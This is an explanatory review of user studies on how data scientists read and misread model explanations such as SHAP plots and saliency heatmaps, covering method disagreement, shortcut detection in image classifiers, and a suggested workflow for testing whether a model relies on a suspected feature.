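Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists which problems they commonly met at work, then built these problems into a task using 1994 US census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model with either the curves of an additive model or SHAP plots of a tree model. The researchers asked about each problem area and counted a problem as noticed if the answer showed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

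| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for 10% of high earners, to imitate filled-in missing values | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not describe current incomes | 10 of 11 |
| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

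Participants could answer the last two from general knowledge of machine learning. They succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts (25%) on the four faults in the data itself, although the questions pointed them to the right columns.

The age fault should have been easy to see. Suppose a table of 10,000 people contains 2,500 high earners, including 80 of the 250 people aged 38. Changing the age of a random tenth of the high earners to 38 raises the share of high earners at that age from 32% to about 65%, so the age curve has a spike at 38. One participant saw the spike and commented: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared averages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP and concluded "All's good!", but those averages came from the same altered table and so contained the same fault.

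Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw plots with rearranged feature names, which made the least important features look the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it as no less ready for deployment and were no more likely to express suspicion. About two thirds of all participants gave the model a high deployment rating.

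For each of the three types of plot, at most 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis meant, and roughly half did not understand it at all. Participants who read the plots more accurately and those with more experience gave lower deployment ratings. Participants also read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots. The study had no group without plots, so it can't show that the tools made people more credulous, and the deployment ratings were survey answers with no consequences.

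### When two methods disagree

In interviews by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 22 of 25 data scientists said that they almost always apply several attribution methods to the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. They rarely compared the scores themselves, which are on different scales, but looked at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these criteria into measures, such as:

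feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same position in both lists. If one method's top three are, in order, prior crimes, age and length of stay in jail, and another's are age, prior crimes and race, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. Feature agreement can look high by chance when a model has few features. Two random top-five lists from seven features share 71% of their entries on average, and never less than 60%.

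For a news text classifier, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the top 11 words. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same patches (rank correlation 0.90), but the pixel scores of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated (0.001). The earlier experiment with clothing pictures showed that heatmaps with unrelated pixel rankings can still look alike.

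The researchers then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. The explanations were for a network that predicts whether software will rate a criminal defendant as high risk. Participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0% of those involving it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched intuition.

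Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five described no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people. Participants could not query the network, so the study couldn't show whether they would have run a reliance test given the chance.

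*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more. Developers would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both flag a problem that doesn't exist. Disagreement is also a useful sign that at least one explanation needs checking, and this training could remove it.

### How developers look for bugs in image classifiers

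In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners an imaginary classifier that tells blind people which room they are in, and asked how they would decide whether it was ready. Most started with the classes the classifier confused. Three quarters of the participants with moderate or high experience discussed searching for less visible faults only when the interviewers prompted them.

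Almost all the explanations that participants used were heatmaps. Some searched the heatmaps for irrelevant objects, and experts also judged from their general shape whether a network had overfitted. Others checked a random selection of heatmaps just before deployment. One participant skipped them for very accurate models: "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." However, a model that relies on a strong shortcut can also reach that accuracy when its test data come from the same source as its training data.

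Most participants also used heatmaps to communicate how well a model performs, for example to clients. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. According to Krishna and colleagues, the study likewise found that building trust was a core goal, alongside improving models and making decisions. Practitioners who want to reassure a client have little reason to choose a heatmap that looks wrong.

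In an earlier study, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) tested what developers can find with better tools by watching 18 practitioners debug a classifier of ten bird species for an hour each. Every training image of one woodpecker contained a cactus, but some test images did not, so this shortcut caused visible errors. A second shortcut caused no visible errors because water accompanied hooded mergansers in both the training and test images.

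The tool combined heatmaps with lists of what they highlighted across many images, described in crowd workers' words. Participants found an average of 3.5 bugs and suitable corrections. However, they did not consider faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them. Some then found such faults by accident while investigating errors, and others found them in the lists, for example by noticing "water" as an unexpected reason for recognising a bird. The lists help in the unknown-signal setting because users don't have to pick the right image first.

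The study had no control group that debugged the bird classifier without explanations. The researchers instead compare the sessions with their earlier interviews, in which most people didn't test their ideas, but those interviews used a different, imaginary model. The interviews may be the same ones reported in the 2023 paper, since the number of people and the task match, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

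### Reporting in medical imaging

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. They conclude that most current machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcuts. The 37 papers concern ways to detect or reduce shortcuts, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary diagnostic studies report or test for them. The conclusion is still worrying, because readers of a paper that doesn't mention shortcuts can't tell whether the researchers looked for them and found none or never looked.

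Clinicians who buy a finished product usually can't retrain it or edit its inputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, therefore advises them to consult validation data and contact the vendor when two attribution methods highlight very different regions. It warns against choosing a heatmap just because it matches clinical intuition.

### Recurring errors

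Developers often generalise from a few convincing examples. In the bird study, some participants formed a theory from very few images and proposed a correction without checking it. If only 10% of heatmaps highlight the background, a person who views 50 can still expect to find five that do, and five examples look persuasive in a presentation. Choosing the images at random beforehand and reporting the share that fit the theory would prevent this.

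People also mistake a feature's importance for a causal effect. One participant in the income survey thought the model was correct to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit assets. The importance score shows how the model uses marital status, not why incomes differ. Another participant gave a plausible explanation for plots in which the feature names had been rearranged, so being able to explain a ranking is poor evidence that it is right.

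People trust plausible explanations partly because of how organisations judge them. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally check explanations against experts' judgement, which they treat as the truth. One company that serves banks complained that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. The complaint may be fair, because LIME can be unstable, but an accurate explanation of a shortcut should also conflict with intuition. More recently, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) used the same standard when it surveyed 37 practitioners about SHAP-based scores for tasks such as generating code. It asked whether the scores matched their own understanding and helped them make decisions.

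Many practitioners don't test whether the model relies on the feature they suspect. Only three of the 18 practitioners in the 2023 interviews tested their ideas by altering images or selecting suitable ones. One proposed masking everything that wasn't white in pictures of kitchens. Others applied a fix and checked whether the model improved, but new data or a different architecture can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the suspected fault.

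Clark and colleagues describe how practitioners who see a heatmap highlight a watermark, and then find that the watermark is more common in one class, can conclude that the network has learned to use it as a shortcut. Both observations can also be true of a network that has not learned the shortcut.

### A workflow that the studies support

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes attribution as useful for triage, debugging and initial audits, but not enough on its own to explain a model's internal computation. The following sequence uses attribution for triage. Different studies support the individual steps, but none tested the whole sequence.

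1. Write down the suspected feature and the class that it should favour.
2. Compute attributions for that class on inputs that contain the feature.
3. Compute the same attributions for a comparison model that does not use the feature.
4. Add, remove or swap the feature and measure the change in the output.
5. Test the model on data from another source.

The second step follows the advice of Adebayo and colleagues, since inputs without the feature may look normal even if the model is faulty. The third guards against features that attract attribution in any model. Developers can train several comparison models on data where the feature is equally common in every class, then confirm with a reliance test that these models ignore it. If a tag receives 24% of the attribution in the suspect model and between 20% and 26% in five comparison models, the heatmap gives no evidence of a shortcut. A share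 of 45% in the suspect model would strengthen the suspicion.

The fourth step provides the most direct evidence, so a developer who can easily edit the feature should start there. Altering an irrelevant part of the input in the same way serves as a control. The external test then shows how much the fault matters at a new source, provided the feature and the label are not linked in the same way there.

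For the income data, the spike at 38 is suspicious. Counting the people of each age would reveal too many 38-year-olds. A comparison model trained without anyone aged 38 would have to estimate their incomes from those of people slightly younger and older, so its curve should have no spike. The developer could then change 38 to 37 in the original model's inputs. One year should hardly matter, so a large drop in the predicted chance of a high income would confirm that the model relies on the exact value. On data from a source that leaves missing ages blank, the model would probably overestimate how many 38-year-olds are high earners.
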